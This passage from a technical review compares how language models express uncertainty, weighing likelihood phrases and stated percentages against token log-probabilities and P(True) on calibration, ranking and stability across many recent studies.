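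A fixed table avoids this error because it gives "possible" the same number whatever the claim. Yeh and colleagues reduced the risk by having models score phrases in neutral sentences. But a table can't help if the model's own estimate of the claim has already affected which phrase it chose. In the story about Priya, the model has to estimate how likely she is to open the fridge if she believes the milk is there, although the model has been told that the milk is on the table. Belem and colleagues did not test judgements of this kind, but the model could similarly confuse its own information with Priya's.

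Tang and colleagues used sentences less likely to provoke strong opinions, such as "They will probably launch before us". They compared the models' numbers for 17 phrases with those of the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

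The study has since appeared in *npj Complexity*. *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, a University of Southern California news article by Ballon, reports that the published version found significant differences for 13 of the 17 phrases. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it at about 80%. But the median for "likely" in Kucharski's larger quiz was 75%, which would reduce the gap to about 5 percentage points. The measured difference between a model and people therefore depends a good deal on which people the researchers asked.

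The wording of the question may also matter. Tang and colleagues asked the models "with what probability do you think" the event would happen, so the answers could also reflect a model's own judgement about the event. Belem and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, which is strictly a question about the meaning of the phrase.

Language made a large difference for some phrases. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-3.5's differed by 65. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which may explain the wide gap. For "highly likely", the difference was 10 points with either model. A researcher who translates a prompt can't assume that the same table of phrases and probabilities will hold in the new language.

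### Working out the numbers from bets

A researcher can infer how a model interprets a phrase from the choices it makes, rather than by asking what the phrase means. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, offered seven models a choice between two lotteries with the same $100 prize. One gave the chance of winning as a percentage and the other as a phrase, such as "likely to win $100". They varied the percentage from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 and repeated each choice 256 times. The value of the phrase is the percentage at which the model picks each lottery half the time.

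This point usually falls between two of the tested percentages. Suppose a model picks the lottery with the known chance 96 times out of 256 when the chance is 45%, and 160 times when it is 55%. Half of 256 is 128, which is midway between 96 and 160, so the phrase has a value of 50%.

The table shows some of the results. The human values are those that Wang and colleagues took from the survey by Belem and colleagues.

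| Phrase | People | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 82.7% |
| Very likely | 90% | 67.8% | 52.3% | 82.8% | 67.1% |
| Likely | 80% | 50.1% | 45.7% | 65.0% | 4.8% |
| Possible | 60% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 30% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 19.9% |
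| Very unlikely | 10% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 18.4% |

Wang and colleagues describe the models' values for the phrases as approximately aligned with human judgements, and the order of the phrases as consistent across models. The numbers support this only loosely. GPT-5 mini's value for "likely" is 30 points lower than people's, and its value for "possible" is close to zero. Qwen 2.5 7B ranks "likely" below "very unlikely".

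The table's values below 5% are imprecise because 5% was the lowest known chance offered. A value below 5% means only that the model usually preferred a known 5% chance to the phrase. The calculation gives 2.5% if the model did so every time, assuming the scale starts at zero. The method can't distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely" for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because both fall below 5%.

Most of these values are lower than the human ones, whereas models that translated phrases directly into numbers tended to give higher values than people. One possible reason is that a choice between bets depends on more than the meaning of a phrase. Many people prefer a known chance to a vague one, even when the vague one could be better. If a model has the same preference, it might take "likely" to mean 75% and still choose a known 55% chance over it. The experiment would then record a value below 55% for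 "likely". That value could help predict how the model will choose between vague and exact offers, but it would be a poor entry in a table meant to give the probability of an event.

The method is also sensitive to grammar. In an early version, Wang and colleagues used longer expressions that fitted badly into the prompt, such as "It's extremely certain to win $100". Qwen 2.5 7B chose a known 15% chance over that offer. With "It's undoubtedly to", its choices switched back and forth as the known chance rose, so the two lotteries were not equal at any single point. Wang and colleagues then replaced these expressions with the short phrases in the table.

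Wang and colleagues then used each model's measured values to replace percentages with phrases in a different set of lotteries, and the models' choices changed. They conclude that a phrase and a percentage with the same meaning can lead to different decisions. But some of the replacements did not have the same meaning. For Qwen 2.5 32B, they replaced 10% and 90% with "somewhat likely" and "almost certain", which had measured values of 46% and 97.5%. Normalised to sum to 100%, these become 32% and 68%, so the odds were very different, which would justify a different choice.

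## Accuracy and calibration compared with log-probability scoring

A model that uses probability phrases as people do can still be wrong about how likely something is. Researchers score both its phrases and its token probabilities against known answers to see whether the phrases are worse. Most of this work concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, which are easy to mark right or wrong.

Researchers often cite *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) to argue that words can do better than token probabilities, but its comparison did not use token probabilities, because the closed APIs of the time did not provide them. Later studies that did use them had mixed results, and several found that phrases did worse.

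### The 2023 result

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. For the phrase method, the model gave its best guess and chose an expression from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a probability using either its value in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey or the fraction of answers with that phrase that were right. To calculate these fractions, they divided the questions into five parts, using four for the calculation and the fifth for testing.

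The "model probability" in this study is a sampled frequency. Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times, took the most common answer and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They used another language model to group differently worded answers that meant the same thing. They used sampling even for Llama 2, whose weights are public. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
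|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency, ten runs | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated percentage, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated percentage, top one of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, human values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, fitted values | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Across all five models and three question sets, phrases with human values had a lower ECE than sampled frequency in 11 of 15 comparisons. Phrases with fitted values had a lower ECE in 14 and tied in one. Fitting didn't help GPT-4 on TriviaQA, where the human values already worked well. The fitting rule may also have added some error, because a phrase kept its human value only if it never appeared in the questions used for fitting. A phrase that appeared once got a value of 0 or 1.

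These results favour asking the model for its confidence, whether in phrases or numbers. Tian and colleagues also had models give four guesses with a percentage for each, and used the highest percentage. This method had a lower ECE than phrases with human-assigned values in 13 of 15 comparisons. They conclude that models express uncertainty in numbers as well as or better than in words.

Phrases also did less well at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by calculating the accuracy of the most confident answers and averaging it over every possible cut-off. Sampled frequency scored higher than phrases with human values in nine of 15 comparisons, lower in five, and the same in one. The measure also rises with a model's overall accuracy, and the most common of ten answers may be right more often than a single answer, so sampled frequency's lead may not come entirely from better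 ranking. Still, the results give little reason to think that phrases are better at picking out the mistakes.

Tian and colleagues define ECE with squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, unlike most other researchers. Under that definition, an ECE of 0.219 would mean a typical gap of about 47 percentage points, but the published figures look more like unsquared gaps. When GPT-3.5 judged whether its own SciQ answers were true, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.309 after rescaling. A model that was fully confident in every answer and wrong 31% of the time would score about 0.31 on both measures with unsquared gaps, but its ECE would be only 0.10 with squared gaps. Comparing these figures with one another is safer than comparing them with the ECE in other papers.

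### How ten samples make a model look overconfident

Choosing the most common of ten answers inflates the confidence estimate. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. Ten runs will usually give an uneven split, and the more common answer will have an average share of 62%, which overstates the model's true probability by 12 points. Tian and colleagues tried 20 runs with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, but 20 runs would still give an average of 59% in this example.

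The sampling settings had a similar effect on the Claude models. Tian and colleagues used the default setting, which sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 70% or more was therefore always chosen, so an answer to which the model gave a probability of 75% could appear in all ten runs.

Neither effect is large enough to explain the worst results. When GPT-4's confidence on TruthfulQA was estimated from how often it gave the same answer across samples, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.445, which means the model gave many wrong answers consistently. Its token probabilities would probably have been similarly miscalibrated.

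Tian and colleagues also corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities for a question to the same power and normalises them. For GPT-4 on SciQ, this lowered the ECE from 0.148 to 0.024 when phrases were converted to the probabilities people assign them, but only from 0.219 to 0.165 for sampled frequency. One reason is that temperature scaling can't change a probability of 1. If all ten runs agree, the confidence stays at 100% however often such answers are wrong, whereas scaling can lower the value of "almost certain". A fairer test would also fit a value to each level of agreement. If unanimous answers were right 78% of the time, ten out of ten would count as 0.78.

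### Phrases against real token probabilities

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used six models with public weights, so they could read the token probabilities directly. The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For every question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

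They measured confidence by P(True), by a percentage the model stated, and by one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", to which they assigned equally spaced values from 0 to 1. The table gives the ECE when the answer appears as the model's own, as in normal chat use, and when it appears in the user's message.

| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrases | P(True), user's answer | Phrases, user's answer |
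|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.233 | 0.513 | 0.441 | 0.161 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.451 | 0.022 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.214 | 0.654 | 0.545 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.194 | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.149 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.655 | 0.713 | 0.548 | 0.403 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.456 | 0.192 | 0.265 |
| Average | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 | 0.190 | 0.240 |

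In normal chat use, P(True) had a lower ECE than phrases in five of the six models, often by a wide margin. Phrases had a lower ECE than stated percentages, also in five of the six. A researcher without access to token probabilities would therefore have done better to ask these models for a phrase than for a number, but either would have been considerably less well calibrated than P(True).

None of the three methods did well. Exactly one of the four options is right, so giving every option a confidence of 25% would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188. The average Brier scores in chat were worse, at 0.297 for P(True), 0.547 for stated percentages and 0.433 for phrases. Most of the error came from confidence that was generally too high. A model's confidence in the four options should have totaled 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

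Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the simplest token score by having the models answer each question normally and reading the probabilities of the letters A to D. In chat, the average ECE for this score was 0.220, and its ECE was lower than that of phrases in all six models and lower than that of P(True) in five. The probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 1, so a model can't be highly confident in all four at once, as it can when asked about each option separately.

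The results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are harder to apply to a closed API because they used log-probabilities to choose each phrase rather than letting the model write it. They computed the log-probability of each of the seven phrases, subtracted the log-probability it had when the prompt contained no question, and took the phrase with the highest result. This corrects for a model's general preference for certain phrases. A researcher who has only the model's text can't make that correction and might get different phrases.

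### Whose answer the model thinks it is judging

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Average confidence was 27 percentage points higher with phrases and 16 points higher with P(True). ECE was also higher, by 0.26 with phrases, 0.18 with stated percentages and 0.10 with P(True). Part of the effect may come from the question's wording, which changed from "your answer" to "the answer" when the answer moved to the user's message.

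The effect also appeared outside multiple-choice questions. When models expressed confidence in phrases, presenting an answer as the model's own raised the average ECE by 0.14 on GSM8K, by 0.08 on TruthfulQA and by 0.18 on MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a closed model, it raised confidence by 22 points with phrases and 8 points with P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report only these differences for GPT-5.2, so the experiment doesn't show which method was best calibrated.

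Their explanation is that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. But on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put all four options into the model's turn. The position of an answer in the conversation was therefore enough to raise the model's confidence, even if the model would not have chosen that answer.

A researcher can improve the calibration of phrases by asking for confidence in a new conversation. After getting an answer in one call, the researcher puts the question and the answer in a new user message and asks how confident the model is that the answer is correct. This requires an extra call but no token probabilities. In the MMLU experiment, it cut the average ECE of phrases from 0.501 to 0.240, and phrases then had a lower ECE than P(True) in three of the six models instead of one. Their average Brier score fell to 0.181, slightly better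 than 0.208 for P(True) and 0.188 for a constant 25%. However, Llama 3.1 70B benefited very little, with its phrases improving only from 0.451 to 0.426.

A model may also favour an answer because it finds it convincing, and moving the answer won't correct that. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models wrong answers without saying who had written them. A model's stated confidence in its own wrong answer was 4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer to the same question, and about the same as in the correct answer.

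### Why the two studies disagree

Tian and colleagues found that phrases usually did better than the model's probability, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that they usually did worse. Sampling explains part of the difference, because it made the probabilities in the earlier study look more overconfident than they were.

The choice of which answers to rate probably matters more. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and rates its confidence in every answer it sees as "high", which counts as 0.83. If it rates only its own answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 3 points. If it rates all four options for each question, only 25% of the rated answers are right and the gap is 58 points. Tian and colleagues asked each model only about its own best guess, so a model that always sounded fairly confident could score well. Rating every option shows whether the model also gives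 high confidence to wrong answers. It is also a closer test for programs like thought-tracing, which have to tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones.

The two studies also tested different models. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave some of the best results for phrases. Results were weaker for Llama 2 70B, the only one of the five models with public weights. Its phrases with human values had a higher ECE than sampled frequency on TriviaQA (0.179 against 0.151) and never ranked its answers better than sampled frequency did. All six models in the main 2026 experiment have public weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. But size alone doesn't explain the results, because the largest model had the second-widest gap in favour of P(True).

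The mapping from phrases to numbers can account for only a small part of the difference in ECE between phrases and P(True), which averaged 0.21. Equal spacing gives "very high" a value of 1, which raises the measured error of an overconfident model. Using the midpoints of seven equal bands instead would move each phrase by at most 0.07. Values fitted to the model's accuracy would remove most of the error in the phrases, but fitting would do the same for P(True).

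### Holding the answers fixed

Comparisons also depend on the text that precedes the answer when a researcher computes its probability. Kim and Kang isolated this effect using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct. They kept the guess and the stated probability fixed and computed the average probability of the guess's tokens after different prompts.

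When scored after the question alone, the guesses had an average token score of 0.149 and an AUROC of 0.568, barely better than chance. When scored after the prompt that produced them, the same guesses had an average score of 0.732 and an AUROC of 0.757. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702, better than the token score in the first case and worse in the second. The choice of prompt clearly changed which method did better in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

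Most of the change came from the instruction to keep the guess as short as possible. Without it, a model might well begin with a full sentence, which would make a two-word answer improbable whether or not it was right. Asking for a probability made little difference to the ranking. With lettered options, where the form of the answer is already fixed, the method with the higher AUROC never changed.

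To decide whether to trust an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score after the prompt that produced the answer. Read this way, token scores beat stated probabilities on average in both AUROC and ECE (0.308 against 0.433). They did not test phrases.

The strongest recent evidence for using a model's wording to measure its uncertainty comes from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, read each response and scored how uncertain its wording sounded. These scores beat stated percentages and token probabilities, and were about 10% better than the next best method in both ECE and AUROC.

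However, the token score in this comparison was a weak baseline because Tao and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the response, including the reasoning before the answer. Suppose a response has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and one answer letter. The average is 0.950 if the letter has a probability of 0.99 and 0.942 if it has a probability of 0.4, so the token that matters most hardly affects the score. The log-probability scores that VOCAL beat were also computed over the whole text.

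The word-based scores had an unfair advantage with some small models. These models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to rate such responses as highly uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones partly by detecting replies in the wrong format.

More recent papers make a narrower claim than Tian and colleagues did. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes stated confidence as "sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities" and warns that the two are not interchangeable. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model without special training tends to state only a few different values, which distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones less well than its token probabilities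 do. A review by Steyvers and Peters, which Petridis and colleagues cite, finds stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than token probabilities.

### Judging sentences and events

There is much less evidence on how well models judge the probability of an event. The closest comparison to thought-tracing's use of phrases is about plausibility. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model was right if it scored the more plausible sentence higher. Both sentences contain the same words, so length and rare words could hardly affect the comparison of their log-probabilities.

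They tested three families of small models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, both before and after training to follow instructions. On pairs like the one about the nanny, the more plausible sentence had the higher log-probability 71% to 82% of the time, while people chose correctly 95% of the time. Comparing log-probabilities gave the right answer 91% to 97% of the time on two easier sets. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four main prompts that asked about plausibility directly. Mistral's results on the harder pairs depended heavily on the prompt.

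| Method | Mistral before instruction training | Mistral after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes or no, with plausibility defined | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

One prompt beat log-probabilities, but a researcher would not have known in advance which one. Only the prompt asking for a rating from 1 to 7 used the model's written answer. For the other prompts, Kauf and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the possible replies. Ratings can tie, as phrases can, and they counted ties as failures.

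Log-probabilities can also be unreliable when a sentence depends on context. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense if she has dressed up as a canary, but not if the text has only called her a cute child. The probability of the word "beak" was higher in the sensible context 90% to 99% of the time, but the probability of the whole sentence was higher there only 76% to 84% of the time. Once "beak" was in the input, the models quickly adjusted to it and sometimes gave the rest of the sentence a higher probability in the context where it made no sense. The thought-tracing paper's claim that phrases performed better than log-probabilities could therefore depend on which tokens were scored.

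Kauf and colleagues tested models with 7 billion parameters and measured only which sentence scored higher. Their results don't show whether either method gives calibrated probabilities, or how well likelihood phrases would have performed.

### Judging quality

A much larger test used stated percentages for a rating rather than for an event. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini assess 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. The articles came from a national assessment of British research that rates work from one to four stars. The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang correlated the model's scores with the average score of each article's department.

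In one version, the model gave a percentage for each of the four ratings. In the other, it gave a single rating, and Thelwall and Yang used the token probabilities to find how likely the alternatives were. In both versions, the article's score was the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities. In one reply of the second kind, the token "3" had a probability of 0.9968, "2" had 0.0032 and "4" had 0.00005, which gave a score of 2.997.

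The token version correlated best with the department averages in 24 of 34 fields, which together contained 98% of the articles. It was slightly better than the usual method of having the model discuss the article before scoring it. The percentage version did much worse overall, although it was best in five of the smaller fields.

The percentages failed mainly because they hardly changed between articles. More than half of the replies were identical, with 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. These replies all have a weighted average of 2.9, so they can't be used to rank those articles. Token scores kept small differences between articles that would all have received three stars.

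The percentages didn't match the model's own ratings either. For articles where it had stated a 40% chance of three stars, more than 90% of its ratings were three stars. The token probabilities came much closer to the ratings it gave in repeated runs. Thelwall and Yang tried only one way of asking for percentages and did not try phrases.

A stated probability can work well enough when a program only needs to pick the best of several candidates. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to make simulated safety tests look more like real use. It repeatedly revised each step of a test and kept the version that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged most realistic. The paper compares three ways of getting that judgement: a token log-probability, a direct choice between two versions, and a probability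 that the model wrote out.

Ahlqvist and colleagues then showed Sonnet 4.6 each finished test beside a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. It preferred the test 12% of the time without revision, 29% with log-probabilities, 30% with direct choices and 37% with written probabilities. With only 50 test scenarios, the eight-point lead of written probabilities over log-probabilities could be due to chance, and they treat the three methods as roughly equal. The program used only the order of the scores, so the written probabilities could have been badly calibrated without affecting the result.

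## Stability under repetition and rewording

The thought-tracing paper gives stability as one reason for using phrases instead of log-probabilities, but it doesn't say what kind. A score could stay the same when a researcher:

- repeats exactly the same prompt;
- rewords the request for confidence, for example by asking for "certainty" instead of "probability";
- rephrases the question or the answer without changing its meaning;
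- lists the options in a different order, or offers more or fewer of them.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. It can also pass all of them by giving everything the same score.

### Repeating the same prompt

Differences between runs depend mostly on temperature. If a model gives "likely" a probability of 0.6 and "very likely" 0.4, it writes "likely" in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before normalising them, which raises the share to 69%. At a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), the model always takes the most probable token, so it writes "likely" every time. Temperature has the same effect on stated percentages.

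Measuring how often a model gives an answer across repeated samples requires some randomness, because greedy decoding would make the frequency either 0% or 100%. Scoring a fixed text by its log-probability requires no sampling, so temperature matters mainly when it changes which answer the researcher scores.

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven models grade texts twice with the same prompt at a temperature of 0. The two grades matched in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the test. One likely cause is tiny rounding differences on the server, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and in a reasoning model one different token early on can change everything after it.

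### Rewording the instructions

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four sets. They kept the questions unchanged and wrote ten versions of the instruction for answering, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". The models used greedy decoding.

For each question, they kept only the instructions that produced an answer with the same meaning as the default one. They then calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores across those instructions and averaged it over all questions:

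robustness = 1 − average standard deviation

Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so robustness runs from 0.5 to 1. Mistral Large gave equivalent answers to a question about titanium under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 five times, so its robustness on that question was 0.5, the minimum. The measure also leaves out instructions that changed the answer, which made up 12% to 36% of the total, depending on the question set.

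Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. Their stability measure applies the robustness formula to differently worded answers in the largest group. Sensitivity measures how much more scores differ between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group. A sensitivity of 0 means the score does not depend on the answer's meaning. The table gives the averages across models on TriviaQA.

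| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The same score, rescaled to fit marked answers (Platt scaling) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
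| Separate model that reads the question and answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Statistic of the model's attention | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Statistic of the model's internal state | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on the internal state after the answer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on the internal state before the answer | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Stated confidence varied less than P(True) when the instructions changed, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the only closed model, P(True) scored higher on both. Across all four question sets, P(True) had a robustness of 0.976 and an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.962 and 0.701 for stated confidence.

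Platt scaling can easily make a score look stable. It squeezes the token scores into a narrower range but keeps their order, so AUROC stays at 0.70. Robustness still rises from 0.95 to 0.99 because all the differences between scores shrink, including the useful ones. A fairer comparison would divide each method's variation across prompts by its variation across questions.

A model that always answers "likely" would have perfect robustness and stability but an AUROC of 0.5, so stability figures are of little use without AUROC. A score can also have a high AUROC without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that scored each question by its difficulty, without using the answer. It had perfect stability, an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0. Such a score could separate easy questions from hard ones, but it would be useless for choosing between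 hypotheses about the same story, which is what thought-tracing does.

High sensitivity isn't enough either, because a score can move in the wrong direction. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right answer, "concave", in some samples and "convex" in others. It stated a confidence of 0 in the right answer and 1 in the wrong one, so its sensitivity was 1.

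### Why token scores move

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so rewording a prompt can change every term in a log-probability score. If a new instruction makes each of an answer's five tokens 10% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls by 41%. An instruction can also shift probability between "anode" and "the anode", which are different strings with the same meaning. Effects like these help explain why the average token score of Kim and Kang's fixed guesses rose so sharply with a different prompt.

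P(True) avoids differences in the length and form of the answer, but the odds of "True" against "False" still depend on the prompt. If a rewording multiplies those odds by 2.7, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.73, while 0.98 rises only to 0.99. Rewording can also change P(True) much more than this. Qwen 2.5 14B correctly named the electrode where oxidation occurs under all ten instructions and stated a confidence of 0.95 each time, but its P(True) was 1.00 for five of the instructions and 0.00 for the other five.

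### Rewording the request for confidence

Stated confidence was robust in the main experiment partly because of the experiment's design. The model answered first, then stated its confidence in reply to a second prompt. If two instructions led to the same answer, the second prompts were almost identical, so there was little to change the confidence.

Xia and colleagues also varied the second prompt. Seven versions asked for a number from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100% or from 0 to 10, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered 13 likelihood phrases with or without letters. Robustness averaged 0.913 over the four question sets, compared with 0.986 when only the answering instruction changed. The average standard deviation was therefore about 0.087, six times the 0.014 found when only the answering instruction changed.

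The seven versions differ in more than wording, and part of the variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. The highest phrase, "almost certain", counts as 0.95, while the number scales go up to 1, so a model that always chose the top of every scale would have a robustness of about 0.98. Changing the scale or the key word affected the scores less than switching to phrases did. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered list of phrases.

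Milder rewording also changes the scores. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in fixed answers to 99 TriviaQA questions. They then asked again in two ways. They paraphrased the original request, and they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average.

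For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the stated likelihood crossed 0.8, so a program that accepted answers above that threshold would have changed its decision. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. DeepSeek gave only nine wrong answers and Sonnet eight, so these differences could be due to chance. Sonnet's interface rejected any temperature setting, so some of Sonnet's changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

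### What a short list hides

Suppose "likely" is scored as 0.7 and "very likely" as 0.9, and a model switches from one to the other when its estimate passes 0.8. A new wording that raises the estimate from 0.72 to 0.78 leaves the score at 0.7, while one that raises it from 0.79 to 0.81 moves the score to 0.9.

Having a model choose from a fixed set of phrases doesn't reduce the average change in its scores. Suppose the phrases' scores are 0.2 apart, the model's estimates are evenly spread, and a rewording raises every estimate by 0.02. One estimate in ten crosses a boundary between phrases, so its score moves by 0.2, and the other nine scores don't change. The average change is 0.02, the same as for the exact estimates. But a researcher who counts identical scores will find 90% agreement for the phrases and none for the exact estimates. The root-mean-square change, which gives more weight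 to large jumps, is higher for the phrases (0.063) than for the exact estimates (0.020).

A short list also carries little information. With six options, the average per answer is at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, and reaches that maximum only if the model uses all six equally often. If the model chooses one phrase for 70% of answers, another for 20% and a third for 10%, the average falls to 1.2 bits and 54% of all pairs of answers are tied.

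Confidence ratings on a percentage scale may carry little information. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and the replies carried only 0.95 to 1.88 bits. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only reduced the share of GPT-5.2's numbers on MMLU that were multiples of five from 94% to 88%.

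### More options or fewer

Dai and Wang repeated the test with shorter scales. They measured efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to how well the model does the task. The efficiency figures below are averages over seven models, and the ECE figures are averages over six.

| Scale | Efficiency | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
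| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The scale from 0 to 20 did best on both measures. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's replies had an entropy of 2.85 bits on this scale and 1.48 on the 0–100 scale, so the model spread its replies more evenly when it had fewer numbers to choose from. The scale from 0 to 5, which has six options like thought-tracing's list, did worst. Its low efficiency may partly reflect the method, which divides confidence into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95. Only a 5 counts as high on that scale, so differences among the other five options don't affect the measure. ECE doesn't use this cutoff, and it was also worst for 0–5.

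Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had 12 people and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the models agreed with people best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. But raters could use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 offered far more than six values. Most of the ratings were also of quality, similarity or harm rather than of the model's own answers.

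Changing the rating scale can change scores even when the task stays the same. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with decimals or only whole numbers, and with or without negative numbers. The researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in one respect.

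Changing one feature of the prompt moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale. The share of texts that changed thirds was 8% to 10% for sentiment and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference. The models ran at their default or recommended sampling settings, so repeating the same prompt would probably have produced some of these changes too.

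### Order and labels

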